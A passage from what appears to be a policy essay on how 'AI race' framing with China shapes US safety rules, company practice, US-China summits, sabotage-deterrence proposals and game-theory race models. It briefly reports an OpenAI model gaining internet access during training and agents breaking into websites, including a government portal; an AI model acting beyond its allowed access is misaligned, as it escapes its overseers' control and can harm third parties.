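Elsewhere in the government, officials have written precisely about accidents. In 1968, with the Cold War arms race well under way, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission set limits on the chance that a nuclear weapon would explode by accident. The chance had to be below one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in a crash or fire. Officials set these limits even though no nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident, and none has since.

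They did have near misses. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in January 1968, and both crashes scattered plutonium. Engineers could also test switches and detonators separately and calculate the odds that all of them would fail, which nobody can yet do for a large AI model. This suggests that AI risk is indeed hard to estimate, but more because engineers can't test a model's parts separately than because there has been no catastrophe to learn from. The nuclear case also shows that a government can set strict safety limits on its own weapons even during a race.

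Biology provides a closer comparison with Trump's AI policy. In May 2025, four months after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump told agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more infectious or deadly. The order cut off funding for such research in China and other countries of concern, but it also limited American scientists. Trump disliked AI regulation, yet he was willing to restrict American laboratories when he believed that a laboratory accident had already killed millions. He also blamed China for that accident, and no powerful industry was promising that such experiments would decide who led the world. Because all three conditions were present, the case does not show how much each one mattered.

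### Causes and amplifiers

The rivalry with China is one cause of the competition framing. Without a capable rival that wants to lead, an American plan would probably not be called *Winning the Race*, and the threat assessment would probably not give a date for China's ambition. The documents' account of the rivalry is mostly accurate. But the rivalry does not explain why the documents are vague about hazards, because Biden's order, Britain's institute and the nuclear safety limits all existed at times of serious rivalry.

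In intelligence assessments, that vagueness probably comes from both the office's mission and its analysts' habits. The evidence cannot separate their effects, because an office hires and trains people for the job it already has. Clayton's new role may help distinguish them, though a single edition would be weak evidence.

The president's view mainly determines how prominent hazards are in policy documents, but incidents can force a change the president did not want. The evidence that incidents have this effect comes mainly from 2026, when there was also an election and the companies were lobbying. It would be stronger if officials had reacted the same way to a serious incident with no election near.

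Hawkishness and industry influence seem to strengthen the competition framing more than they cause it. Hostility to China makes that framing useful to almost anyone who wants money or a law passed, but hazard language has grown and shrunk independently of that hostility. Companies have asked for both framings at different times, and they have influenced whether safety rules bind them more than whether officials think there is a race. Industry could still be a cause in one respect, because nobody can tell how much of Trump's view of regulation came from the investors who supported him.

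## Effects on safety rules and company practice

The competition framing matters most if it changes what governments and companies do about safety. Years before he argued that China is not racing, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and a Cambridge colleague distinguished the dangers of a race from the dangers of talking about one (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh 2018, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*). A real race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety, but the talk can do harm even if nobody is racing. People who fear that a rival is about to win have little patience for long discussions about how to use AI well, and they may start the race they fear.

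The paper is five pages long and relies more on argument than evidence. Others have since repeated its claim. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) held that the race makes precautions and cooperation less likely, whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality", and a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) warned that the framing can become self-fulfilling. Actual decisions are a better test of the claim, but a politician who cites China when scrapping a rule might have scrapped it anyway, so it helps to ask what would probably have happened if nobody had mentioned China.

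### The repeal of Biden's order

Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government (Defense One, 2024). At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans (The Washington Times, 2024).

Three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump replaced it with *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He made "global AI dominance" national policy and called for AI free from "ideological bias", but did not name China. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered that goal of dominance.

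The argument about China had reached Trump's circle before the election. Fortune (2024) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who complained in July 2024 that Americans would "hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while China pressed on. His partner Ben Horowitz said they had discussed the Republican proposals with Trump at a dinner. But Trump had promised to repeal the order in December 2023, citing free speech, and would almost certainly have done so without the argument about China.

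When David Sacks defended the repeal after R1 came out, he dismissed the idea that China would restrict its own companies, saying "Obviously not", as Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* reports. But China already regulated them. According to Abiri, China's 2023 rules require companies offering generative AI to the public to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". Regulators had dropped a stricter licensing requirement from the draft. The rules are largely about censorship, but complying with them still takes time, and Biden's order did not require American companies to get approval before releasing a model.

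### Attempts to bar state laws

China featured much more openly in the campaign against state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. Supporters of the moratorium warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to win was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

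Trump tried again in December with an executive order. According to the text in the Federal Register (2025), the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and its companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. Trump then gives three complaints about state laws:

- Fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups.
- Some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models.
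- Some states regulate business beyond their borders.

These complaints came from older disputes about business regulation and politics, and none of them depends on China, though the race made them urgent. A company that sells the same product in fifty states would prefer one set of rules even if no other country had AI. Trump's example of bias is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which has little to do with whether American frontier models stay ahead of Chinese ones. He also told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, although those can slow companies down too.

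A president cannot cancel state laws by himself, so the order relied mainly on threats. Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The following month, according to Fortune (2026), Sacks said he worried that "we could lose the AI race" if the states had 1,200 different AI laws.

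Some states still adopted their own AI safety rules. California passed a law in September 2025 requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's governor signed a similar one in the same month as Trump's order.

In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By late September, Congress seemed unlikely to pass anything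 on AI before the midterms except a weak measure on electricity costs (News From The States, *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026).

Companies would have asked Congress to override state laws even without the argument about China, and Republicans who dislike regulation would still have supported them. The argument probably made the request sound more respectable, but the request still failed in the most important vote.

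### A delay of twelve days

Trump called off a testing order in May 2026 and signed a nearly identical one soon afterwards, which is the closest thing to an experiment on how the argument about China affects safety rules. If he called off the first order because of that argument, the measurable effects were a twelve-day delay and a cut in the maximum review period from 90 days to 30.

The shorter period is the more important effect. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but accepted that 90 days was a real burden on a company, citing an observation that developers had recently released six models in three months. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Sacks, who had objected to 90 days, praised the final version. A company with no interest in China would also prefer the shorter wait.

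Trump faced political pressures besides competition with China. Days before the cancelled ceremony, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies urged him to make testing mandatory. Lennett notes that some officials had publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but neither version of the order went that far. The race argument therefore helped weaken a rule that was already voluntary, but did not block it.

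### Abiri's three premises

Abiri, a law professor, turns from the causes of deregulation to whether it works. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* attacks what Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Governments that hold this belief expect to win first and deal with the dangers later. Abiri argues that the belief makes sense only if three things are true:

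1. **Leads last.** A burst of speed produces an advantage that rivals cannot quickly erase.
2. **Rules slow companies down a lot.** Removing them gains enough time to matter.
3. **Speed brings net security.** The benefits of getting there first exceed the dangers of releasing AI with little oversight.

Abiri's main evidence on whether leads last is weak. The top American model's advantage over the top Chinese model on a public leaderboard fell from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025, but these percentages depend on an arbitrary scale. The gap on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, also fell during 2024, from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3, but by then the best models from both countries scored so high that the exam could hardly distinguish them. CAISI's harder tests in 2026 put Chinese models six to eight months behind.

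Abiri's figures on cost are more persuasive. The price of running a model of a given ability fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. An ability that only the richest laboratories can offer this year may be cheap for everyone in two years. Lawfare adds that AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing, and that new weapons have historically spread quickly to any country able to build them.

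The United States can keep a lead even if it cannot keep any particular ability to itself. American companies have stayed ahead by developing something better each time Chinese companies caught up. How much a six-month lead matters depends on what a country can do in six months. If AI could soon improve itself very quickly, as Aschenbrenner argues, the lead would matter a great deal. Evidence from ordinary progress cannot rule out such rapid self-improvement.

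Abiri relies heavily on environmental law when discussing the burden of rules. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner inventions. Abiri goes further and says environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", although both carmakers also had generous government support. But AI safety work does take time. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

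The effect on a national lead depends on the kind of rule. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, and a new rule delays every release by one month. They can train the next model while the government tests the last one, so the lead in released models shrinks to five months and stays there. Now suppose a different rule slows development itself by 10%:

12 months × 10% = 1.2 months of progress lost each year

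The six-month American lead would last five years if Chinese companies kept up their current pace, and longer if they depend on copying American models. Biden's order mostly required reports, so it was the less burdensome kind of rule. A long pause would be far more burdensome than either kind.

In discussing net security, Abiri considers the current dangers of hacking and disinformation, then biological weapons, and later loss of control. The current dangers are the easiest to check. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and releasing it early without testing gives defenders no head start. Trump accepted this reasoning when he signed the testing order in June.

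In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) similarly argue that, in military AI, talk of an arms race has let technology companies replace established safety engineering with looser standards of their own. They write that unreliable models in weapons and power stations would then give China something to exploit. They point out that the engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed firm limits on the risk from nuclear power during the race with the Soviet Union. Their evidence is mostly about how people use words such as "safety" and "red-teaming", and does not show that AI systems fielded under looser standards have failed more often. However, in January 2026 the Pentagon decided to let a board waive testing requirements, which is the sort of change they feared.

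The Regulation Sacrifice depends on all three premises, so Abiri can defeat it by refuting any one of them. The doctrine is easier to refute because it is so extreme. Few officials would say that *no* reduction in risk is worth a month's delay, and both Biden and Trump accepted some testing. Abiri's evidence is much weaker against a moderate version, in which officials accept light rules but refuse burdensome ones because of China.

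### Commercial rivals and national rivals

Companies can cut safety work even without pressure from governments. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. It attributed the hurry to competition with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI, all of them American. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Automation may speed up routine checks, but people still need time to find dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

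Some companies have also made their safety promises depend on what others do. In October 2024 Anthropic said in its safety policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar provision in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risks had changed and say publicly what it was doing.

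Such provisions make sense when anyone can already download a model that helps people make weapons, because another company then adds little safety by withholding its own. But every company can use the least careful one to justify weaker safeguards, so the common standard may end up no higher than that company's.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause training. Its original 2023 policy had committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever other companies did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such promises made little sense for one company while its competitors carried on. According to The Next Web, critics later cited the decision in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

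Rivalry among American companies was probably more responsible than rivalry with China for Anthropic dropping the commitment and OpenAI hurrying its tests. If every Chinese laboratory had closed in 2025, Anthropic would still have faced OpenAI and Google, whose models were much closer to its own than any Chinese model was. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had nearly the same reasons to act as they did.

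China matters more to the possible solutions. American companies could in principle agree to slow down together, or Congress could require them to, so that none would be at a disadvantage for acting alone. Neither arrangement would bind companies in China. Abiri quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling Congress in 2023 that an American pause would only "hand over its power" to adversaries. Rivalry with China thus gives the government a reason not to relieve pressure that comes mostly from commercial rivalry.

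Commercial and national competition sometimes overlap. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman wrote that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. He described DeepSeek as a business rival and did not mention the Chinese state.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) gives some idea of how this pressure works. Participants in a simulated race chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and gave them a chance to catch up. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Their general willingness to take risks did not by itself explain the pattern. The participants were not running companies, and the experiment did not test political language. But if the result holds outside the laboratory,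 telling developers that they are losing could make them less careful, even when they are ahead.

### Where security arguments have helped

National security has also been one of the few arguments for AI safety that both parties accept. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to obtain safety test results from companies. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called Trump's June 2026 order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. An office that tests models for hacking ability because it fears China may also find that an American model is dangerous no matter who uses it.

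Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, serves both competition and safety. A thief who copies them can remove the safeguards and run the model without supervision. A week before Biden left office, his Commerce Department issued a rule that restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models and required foreign data centres to meet security standards before they could receive large numbers of American chips. The rule was mainly meant to keep the United States ahead of China, but it would also have made theft by criminals harder. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025.

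Safety rules based on security arguments leave some gaps. Better protection against intruders does not help if a company's own model misbehaves during internal use, and outsiders cannot judge a test whose results are classified.

Companies have also shown that they can stop during a race. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, Axios reported. On 20 September it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access, and it resumed on 1 October. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Also in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had fallen short in alignment tests.

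OpenAI paused even though Trump talked about beating China throughout those weeks, so the race language did not make a pause impossible. The pause was short. Shelving a finished model was probably a bigger loss for OpenAI than the pause, although it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have paused for longer with less competition. It also paused only after a model had got out onto the internet, whereas the commitment that Anthropic abandoned would have required a pause before anything went wrong.

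## Effects on China, cooperation and the risk of war

Chinese officials also read American strategy documents. If they take talk of a race as a threat and speed up their own AI development in response, the documents could help create the rivalry they describe.

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao of Tsinghua University in Beijing calls the language of a race "not merely rhetorical". Xiao argues that people who think one country's gain is the other's loss will interpret even a precaution as a hostile move, which makes the security dilemma worse. However, Xiao names no Chinese decision that followed from an American document.

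Chinese state media mostly accept the idea of a race. Asia Times (2026) quotes a July commentary in the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, which called American "panic" understandable because Chinese models had become so good. The columnist Chen Xia complained that Washington would never compromise on access to technology or export controls. These complaints are more about access to chips than about describing AI as a race.

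### Separating the words from the controls

Race language and export controls usually appear together, so it is hard to tell which one Beijing is reacting to. In a few episodes, their effects can almost be separated.

China reacted more strongly to tighter American chip controls than to *Winning the Race*, one of the bluntest statements of the competition framing. The Biden administration tightened the controls on 2 December 2024, and the next day China retaliated by banning exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. The White House published *Winning the Race* in July 2025. Three days later China released a plan for global AI governance, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international AI organisation. The American plan may not have influenced these competing proposals at all, because Beijing had already scheduled the conference where it presented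 them and Xi had launched a similar initiative in 2023.

Words can matter more when they reveal an intention. Defending the renewed H20 sales in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported in August that Chinese leaders had found such remarks insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Beijing already wanted companies to use Chinese chips. Even so, this is the clearest case of American words changing Chinese behaviour, because Washington was loosening its export controls at the time.

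Beijing was also slow to accept the more powerful H200. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains that China's leading AI companies wanted the chips, but security hawks feared dependence on the United States. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still saw "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that says it is in a race to win may withdraw its chips at any time, so talk of a race can prolong the effect of controls that Washington has relaxed.

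The controls changed what Chinese companies did. Asia Times reports that they bought second-hand chipmaking machines, smuggled in Nvidia chips, trained models in Southeast Asian data centres and turned to distillation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* concludes that American restrictions failed to slow China. That is too confident, because the paper also admits that nobody can know what would have happened without the restrictions. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind".

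Neither the controls nor the recent race language can explain China's basic ambition, because its 2030 target dates from 2017.

### The summits of 2026

Xiao also argues that race language makes cooperation politically difficult to propose, because a proposal looks like a concession. Trump and Xi's three meetings in 2026 provide some evidence on this claim.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) that they signed nothing on AI.

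At the White House in September, Xi said that AI should always be "under human control", while Trump resisted new limits (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). But they set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for all AI. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). The White House did not define what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) says it was unclear what each side would tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026)).

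On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Three days later Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also wanted to be "very careful" about AI's bad elements (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes his hour-long meeting with Xi that day as warm.

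BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the presidents had agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. That account warrants some caution because it also said they had agreed to maintain their trade truce, while a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne suggested that the truce would have to wait for a December summit.

Bessent gave more detail the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first promise would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second might not. In the same interview, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

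This record shows that race framing does not always block cooperation. In July Trump said of AI that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win", yet he later agreed to talks, an incident channel and a military pledge with China.

The cooperation is shallow, though. The agreements, as officials have described them, do not require either country to slow down, share test results or admit inspectors. Chen Xia predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses", and so far the summits have produced roughly that.

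It is less clear that race language is the reason. Biden's officials spoke more freely about AI's hazards, but they got only one round of official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, and the statement on nuclear weapons that November. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* attributes the statement to careful and often halting dialogue that people outside government helped to sustain. Similar results under two presidents suggest that distrust matters more than language, although Biden was also tightening chip controls.

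AI agreements are also hard to verify. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI often work the same way, so inspectors would need access to both countries' military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest instead that leading governments and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognisable.

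Race framing may also make safety warnings less believable. Lee explains that when Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, Chinese officials first suspected hype or a pretext for denying China access. They later worried that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese networks stayed exposed, which gave Beijing a reason to want rules on misuse and crisis communication. The suspicion faded within weeks, but similar suspicion could matter more if a warning required a quick response.

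### Fear of a sudden advantage

A government might start a war because it expects to be helpless later. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *p* that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would cost it *L*. An attack would cost *C* and has a chance *s* of preventing the advantage. Attacking then looks better than waiting if

s × p × L > C

With *p* at 10% and *s* at 50%, an attack makes sense only if the damage from attacking, *C*, is less than 5% of the loss the government fears, *L*. If *p* rises to 60%, the limit rises to 30%. But if the rival's nuclear retaliation would be as bad as domination, *C* equals *L* and no probability is high enough to justify an attack. The formula is a simplification, but it shows where race language could matter, because a White House that promises "global dominance" gives its rivals reasons to raise their estimates of both *p* and *L*.

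The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks *L* is smaller than many people assume. AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, because nobody could test such a strike under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep key systems offline. Even a country with a huge technological lead could not safely invade a nuclear power. Karl Mueller, also a contributor, points out that leaders who wrongly believe a disarming strike is imminent may still attack first.

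### Sabotage as deterrence

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the national AI commission, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI proposed turning this fear into a system of deterrence. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a country tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every country would expect this, none would try.

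In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think threats of sabotage are likely anyway and want to make them stable.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalating series of options, from cyberattacks and tampering with a model to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It cites precedents such as American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. Neither target had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen if a state attacked China or the United States. The effects of sabotage can also be temporary. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran continued to enrich uranium.

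Critics dispute almost every part of MAIM:

- **Observation.** AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries cannot reliably see how close a rival is. Satellites can find a data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are training.
- **Timing.** MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines what such a threat would need in order to deter. There has to be a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt before anyone builds a smarter-than-human system.
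- **Credibility.** A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could carry out the threat without nuclear weapons.
- **Escalation.** *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is partly sympathetic, because mutual deterrence would slow both sides down. But if developers learned to block cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a threat, which would be dangerously unstable.

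The first and last objections are the most worrying combination. American intelligence once overestimated the number of Soviet missiles many times over, and the main cost was money. Under MAIM, a similar mistake about a training run could lead to an attack on a data centre. The proposal also fits badly with American policy, which openly seeks dominance, because MAIM would make such a bid grounds for sabotage.

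The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* summarises a game-theory paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, which concludes that a race to superintelligence would threaten international stability more than the nuclear race did. If superintelligence really brings the advantage that makes a country want to race, it also gives the rival a strong reason to attack. People who doubt that advantage have less reason either to fear such an attack or to race.

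### Failures that look like attacks

War could also begin without anyone wanting to strike first. Xiao warns that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a coordinated attack, and that AI acts too fast to leave officials much time to tell the difference. OpenAI's agents have already broken into websites, including an Australian government portal. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether anyone had ordered it.

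The incident channel could help in this situation, but the White House has not defined what counts as an incident. An American official might hesitate to report a failure that reveals what a secret model can do, and a Chinese official might not believe the report.

Keeping humans involved in military decisions offers some protection. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more. But an officer who has two minutes to approve a high-confidence recommendation from an AI system might have no good way to question it.

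### Kreps's case for speed

Most of these dangers depend on uncertainty about what a rival can do or intends to do. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps therefore argues that faster progress towards AGI could make relations safer. She thinks the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when everyone expects a powerful technology but doesn't know how close anyone is to it, and that the risk of miscalculation grows the longer this lasts. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

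Kreps expects AGI to help leaders predict the consequences of their decisions. For example, it could simulate how a blockade would affect a rival's domestic politics, or estimate how likely a clash between allies would be to spread. Governments would keep their own systems but could agree on common methods for testing them. If the systems' forecasts partly matched, diplomats would have a shared starting point.

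Kreps assumes that governments can see published test results, computing power and other signs of progress, and admits that a country may lose an advantage by revealing more than its rival. AGI might also make confident mistakes that leaders trust. In the opposing chapter, Miles Brundage argues that fast competition leads developers to cut corners on safety and makes international crises more likely.

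Kreps is right only if racing shortens the uncertain period by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk of war, and if the world is safer afterwards. For example, if the chance of war is 1% a year for twenty years, the total risk is about 18%. If racing halves the period to ten years but doubles the yearly risk to 2%, the total is still about 18%. Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer, the uncertain period will be short anyway and governments gain little by racing.

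Kreps's argument for openness is stronger than the argument for speed. American officials could correct exaggerated claims about Kimi K3 within weeks because they could test the model. Chinese officials can't download the best American models, so they have to guess more. Washington could reduce that uncertainty by publishing more about what those models can do, though it would have to avoid making them easier to copy.

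## Whether racing makes catastrophe more likely

Brundage's argument that fast competition leads developers to cut corners is hard to test because nobody has yet finished a race to superintelligence, so researchers have used mathematical models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known one, which is simple enough to work through by hand. Both sides of the argument can cite it, because in the model disaster becomes more likely as competitors grow more hostile and less likely as the leader pulls further ahead.

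### A race between two teams

In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

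Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ.

1. The leader chooses safety *s*. If the trailing team lets it win, the trailing team gets 1 − *e* with probability *s* and otherwise nothing, which averages *s*(1 − *e*).
2. To overtake, the trailing team has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions. Its own safety must be just below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ.
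3. The trailing team stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, capped at 1. The probability of disaster is then 1 − *s*.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
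| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

These percentages are not forecasts, since a lead of 0.2 means only that the leader could take a fifth of all possible precautions and still tie with a rival that took none. The ratio of lead to enmity is more useful, because many real policies change both. Suppose export controls widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also made each country dread the other's success twice as much, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1. The chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 70%. A wider lead makes the race safer only if it grows by a larger proportion than enmity does.

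Race language probably affects enmity more than it affects the lead. An official who believes that the free world will not survive a Chinese victory has an enmity, *e*, close to 1. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, warned that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to lag behind. Rendall and colleagues quote this warning and compare the attitude it describes to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Taken literally, the slogan implies an enmity above 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues left out of their paper.

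### What the teams know about each other

The most surprising result concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than haste. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
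| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team has to cut its precautions if it knows a rival is right behind it. It has less reason to if it knows neither its own capability nor its rival's, because a small cut probably won't change who wins. Two teams that each know only their own capability fall in between, at 33%.

This complicates the case for Washington calming Beijing by publishing more about American models. But Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out war, the danger that openness is mainly supposed to reduce, and they accept that secrecy can get in the way of trust. In a later model, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that information lets teams relax if they learn they are far apart, but gives them more reason to hurry if they learn they are close.

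The effect of a public test therefore depends partly on its result. Evidence that Chinese models are eight months behind should reassure American developers, and a claim that they are only weeks behind should worry them. False alarms are dangerous for the same reason. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead but believes it is only 0.2 ahead will accept an 80% chance of disaster when 50% would have been enough to win.

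Going from two teams to five also raises the risk in both rows of the table, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. Describing AI as a contest between two countries obscures this risk, because several American companies are also racing one another.

Trager and other co-authors have examined whether safety research can backfire by leading developers to take more risks. A small change to the 2013 model shows how such a response can cancel the benefit. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4. If researchers then discover a method that adds 0.1 to every team's safety without slowing anyone down, the trailing team still has a reason to overtake whenever the leader's total safety is above 0.4. The leader therefore drops 0.1 of its own precautions to stay in front, and the chance of disaster remains 60%. The method would reduce the risk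 only if it added more than 0.2, because at 0.2 the trailing team has no precautions left to drop.

Research that makes precautions quicker works much better. If each precaution took half as much time, the same leader could reach a safety of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%. This result depends on the model's simple scoring rule, but it suggests that a faster way of testing an AI model may keep more of its benefit under competition than a discovery that merely makes everyone feel safer.

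### The case for keeping a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for racing partly on safety grounds. In the essay that warned about a lead of "mere months", he also wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, the United States could use part of its lead for alignment work during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly design better ones. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

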